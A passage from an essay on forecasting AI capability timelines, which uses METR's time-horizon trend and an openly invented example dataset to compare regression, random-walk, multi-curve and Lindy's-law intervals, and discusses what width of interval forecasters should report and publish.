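In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had noisier progress. A straight line through the data gives a yearly noise, in natural-log units, of 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. At three doublings a year, that is 2.3 doublings of noise, while the curve they fitted on logarithmic scales gives 1.2. Both figures are unreliable because they extrapolate far beyond the fastest technology in the set, DNA sequencing, which improved by only about 1.2 doublings a year. But both are higher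 than the invented data's noise of 0.5 doublings a quarter, or 1.0 a year, which suggests that this assumption is not pessimistic.

### Adding what the formulas leave out

Both formulas assume that the data measure what they appear to measure, that growth is exponential, and that the process stays the same. A forecaster can widen the interval to allow for each assumption being wrong. The calculations below start from the plain random walk.

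**Measurement error.** The scatter already includes random errors in measuring individual models, but not an error shared by all of them. A constant shared error doesn't matter when forecasting what METR will publish, because it affects the forecast and the result equally. It does matter when forecasting when AI will do month-long jobs. METR thinks its choice of tasks could often change horizons by a factor of two. Treating that factor as a 90% range adds 0.37 to an error variance of 3.45, which widens the random-walk range only from a factor of 10 to a factor of 12. The same allowance would widen the regression interval proportionally more, from a factor of 2.6 to a factor of 3.4.

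A forecaster who is unsure which curve to use can weight several. Suppose the exponential gets a weight of 50%, a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before gets 25%, and a curve on which each doubling takes 10% more gets 25%. Their central estimates for reaching month-long (167-hour) tasks are 24, 19 and 31 months, respectively. To combine the curves, the forecaster calculates each one's probability of having reached 167 hours by a given date and takes the weighted average. The 90% interval runs from the date when that average reaches 5% to the date when it reaches 95%. The forecaster has to choose the weights mostly by judgment, because the four curves fitted to METR's results described them about equally well.

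To allow for a change in the trend, suppose also that the doubling time has a 10% chance of falling to two months immediately, and that growth has a 10% chance of stopping for good before models reach month-long tasks.

| Included in the interval | 90% range for month-long tasks, in months after the last model |
| --- | --- |
| Regression line | 19 to 30 |
| Random walk with drift | 14 to 46 |
| … and shared measurement error | 14 to 47 |
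| … and three curves | 13 to 64 |
| … and a possible regime change | 11 to never |

After the second row, the early end of the interval hardly moves, while the late end keeps getting later. If the chance that growth stops for good is above 5%, a 90% interval will include "never", whatever the data. Probabilities of arrival by certain dates are then more useful. With every allowance included, the invented forecast gives a 7% probability of arrival within 12 months, 54% within 24, 77% within 36 and 83% within 48. The regression line alone gives about 1 in 2,000 within 12 months and near certainty within 48.

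A forecaster who uses the correlated-shock formula should put less weight on a separate regime change, because the forecast errors Farmer and Lafond measured already include the ordinary trend breaks in the histories of 53 technologies.

A less formal method is to draw the possible futures by hand. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, dynomight drew 50 curves through the 80% time horizons and counted how many had reached each threshold by each year. The median date for one-month tasks was 2032, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to 2039. dynomight argues that formal models are worth the trouble when the rules are well understood and their consequences are complex, as with climate. A forecast of one rising line meets neither condition, and its equations can obscure that someone made up the important numbers.

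That seems right about the weights, but hand-drawn curves can still be summarized incorrectly. dynomight's 10th percentile is 2029.5 for one-year tasks and 2029.2 for ten-year tasks. A rising curve reaches one year before ten, so the ten-year date can't be earlier if every curve counts. The percentiles apparently cover only the curves that reached each threshold by 2050. Only 54% reached ten years by then, so counting the rest would move the median date for that threshold from the table's 2037.7 to after 2045.

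### What averaging cannot repair

Averaging forecasts reduces the standard error only slightly when their errors are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging two forecasts reduces it by less than 3%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by about 5%.

Such correlations are common. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law, under which costs fall with time, with Wright's law, under which they fall with cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' errors had the same sign and similar size, so averaging their forecasts would have helped little.

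Chatfield describes a worse case, in which economists had proposed ten models of the oil price using data up to 1980. The models' forecasts for 1990 were often far apart, yet none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. By one estimate, only about 20% of the total predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future within the chosen model, so an interval from a single model would be less than half as wide as it should be. Averaging the models recovers some of the missing width, but it can't account for possibilities that none of them includes.

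All three curves in the invented example depend on the assumptions that human working time is a good measure of difficulty beyond the longest tasks anyone has tested, and that developers keep building models as fast as they can. A fourth curve would depend on them too. The forecaster can give each assumption its own probability of failing, as with the regime change above, or state that the forecast is conditional on it.

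### How far forward to extend a trend

Kokotajlo has suggested extending a trend about as far forward as it goes back. The random-walk formula gives this rule some support, because the two parts of the error variance are equal when τ equals m, and beyond that distance most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the slope. But a forecast that follows the rule can still be very imprecise. For the invented data, the limit is 33 months, and the 90% range at that distance is a factor of 19 either way.

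The rule also depends on when the trend began. METR's record starts with GPT-2 in February 2019, so in November 2026 the rule would allow nearly eight more years of extrapolation. The faster trend began around the start of 2024, so the rule allows slightly under three more years, until late 2029. If horizons double every four months, they would grow from 27 hours to 125 years, the AI Futures Project's threshold for automated coding, in about 53 months, or spring 2031. A forecaster who follows the rule can therefore use the fast trend to predict when AI will complete month-long tasks, but not when it will reach that threshold.

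Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses a trend's age to estimate how much longer it will last. He disputes the argument that AI progress must level off soon because every exponential eventually does. He agrees that it will level off, but says this doesn't show when. As examples of mistaken forecasts, he cites United Nations forecasters, who kept predicting that falling birth rates would flatten, and energy forecasters, who kept predicting the same of solar installations. He ranks the S-curve from Ge and colleagues first among such errors.

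For someone with no understanding of what drives a trend, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. AI has been scaling up since about 2019, so he expects roughly seven more years, with a 22% chance of less than two. The formula behind the 22% is

probability of lasting at least f more years = a / (a + f)

where a is the present age. With a at 7 and f at 2, this gives 78%. The seven years is a median, because under this formula the average is infinite. The 90% interval runs from about four months to 133 years.

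The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed the same formula in 1993, arguing that an observer is unlikely to be seeing something at a special moment in its life. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that this argument works only for an observer who does not know the age. Half of all processes under way at a random moment are in the first half of their lives. But once the observer learns that a process is seven years old, its chance of reaching nine depends on how many such processes survive from seven years to nine, which Gott's argument does not determine. The formula is right only if the chance of surviving to a given age is inversely proportional to that age, which means that the process has no natural time scale.

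Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had last won the World Series in 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning it by 2005. Assuming that they had the same chance each year as any other team gives 26%. They won in 2005. One win proves little, but the number of teams was clearly relevant, and the rule doesn't use it.

AI has natural time scales too. Data centers take years to build, and spending cannot outgrow the economy. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* illustrates this objection with Tesla, which would take over the world economy if a few years of its growth were extended far enough. Alexander mostly accepts the point. He prefers forecasts based on causes and offers Lindy's law only for people who reject them. His example of the air-speed record, which stopped at about 3,500 km/h, shows that an engineer could have made a better forecast than Lindy's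 law.

His choice of 2019 is harder to defend. He says the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed shape, and METR's trend steepened in about 2024. In early 2026, the trend was therefore about two years old, which gives a 50% chance of another change within two years, rather than the 22% from starting in 2019. The change could be a further speed-up, so this doesn't favor a plateau, but forecasters should give such changes substantial weight.

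### What a wide interval is good for

Chatfield concedes that a realistic 95% interval may be so "embarrassingly wide" that it is of little use except to show how uncertain the future is. Some forecasters publish 50% intervals instead, but he dislikes these because half of all results should fall outside them. A wide distribution still gives the probability of an event by a given date, which many decisions depend on.

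A precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 1%. In the invented example, the chance of month-long tasks within a year is 0.05% under the narrow interval from the regression line and 7% under the wide interval, which includes every allowance. The precaution is therefore worth taking only under the wide interval.

A wide interval can also justify choosing a slower project. Suppose a project is useful only if it finishes before AI can do month-long tasks. With every allowance included, a two-year project has a 46% chance of finishing in time and a four-year project has a 17% chance, so the longer project is the better choice if it would be worth at least 2.7 times as much. The regression line gives the four-year project practically no chance, so anyone relying on that line would rule it out.

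The philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to real forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which is roughly how long a book takes to have an effect. A new book therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value, though he once thought it was too late to write another. He also notes that in early 2026 Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI soon, had a median of 2030 but an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050, and that this range has quite different implications for planning than the median alone.

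Ord recommends that governments hedge against AI arriving early, and that people already working on AI risk put some effort into research fields, organisations and training whose benefits come later. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines* accepts the uncertainty but objects that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. A better uncertainty interval would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the value of projects.

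People can also misuse a wide interval. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes two opposite errors: discarding the error bars, and treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Ord compares the second to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. The complaint about width is fair for some decisions, though. A range of 14 to 46 is little help to a company that must sign a contract for one particular month.

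### What a forecaster should publish

Readers can't judge an interval without knowing what went into it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, discloses this well. It extends METR's trend to estimate when models will reach horizons of a day, a week, a month and a year, using one line that starts in 2019 and another that starts in 2023. It calculates 90% bands by resampling the models 10,000 times. The paper says that the bands reflect variation among the selected models but not uncertainty in METR's tasks, and that the dates hold only if the trend continues.

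The paper describes its method, so readers can see that it still has problems. It follows METR's fitting rule and omits models with horizons above 16 hours. Those measurements are unreliable, but omitting only the highest results tends to flatten the recent end of the trend line. Resampling models also treats their deviations from the trend as temporary, so the bands are closer to the regression interval than to the random-walk interval.

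A forecaster should state how many models the fit uses and how many developers they come from, since related models provide less information than independent ones. The forecaster should also list the start dates, task sets, success rates and curves they tried, and the forecast date each combination gave. If 96 combinations give dates from 2027 to 2033 and the forecaster publishes only 2028, readers will assume the interval around 2028 covers all the uncertainty.

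The next step should be a hindcast, with its limits stated. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits its trend to models released before coding agents became widely used and compares the prediction with later models, but says that this cannot validate the future path. The limits are severe when the record is short. Farmer and Lafond's method needs six models for each fit, so the 12 invented models allow 21 overlapping forecasts. Only one of these reaches 18 months, the longest period covered, so the data cannot test a 24-month forecast. Farmer and Lafond addressed this problem by pooling data from many technologies.

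The forecaster should also publish predictions that will resolve soon. Publishing a 90% range for the next model each quarter gives four results a year. If the ranges are right and the errors are independent, two or more of the four results should miss only about 5% of the time. These short-term predictions can reveal an interval that is far too narrow, but they don't show whether deviations from the trend last, because the regression and random-walk ranges are nearly the same three months ahead, extending by factors of 2.1 and 1.9 on either side of the forecast. A year ahead, the factors are 2.3 and 4.3, so a horizon three times the forecast would fall outside the regression's range but inside the random walk's.
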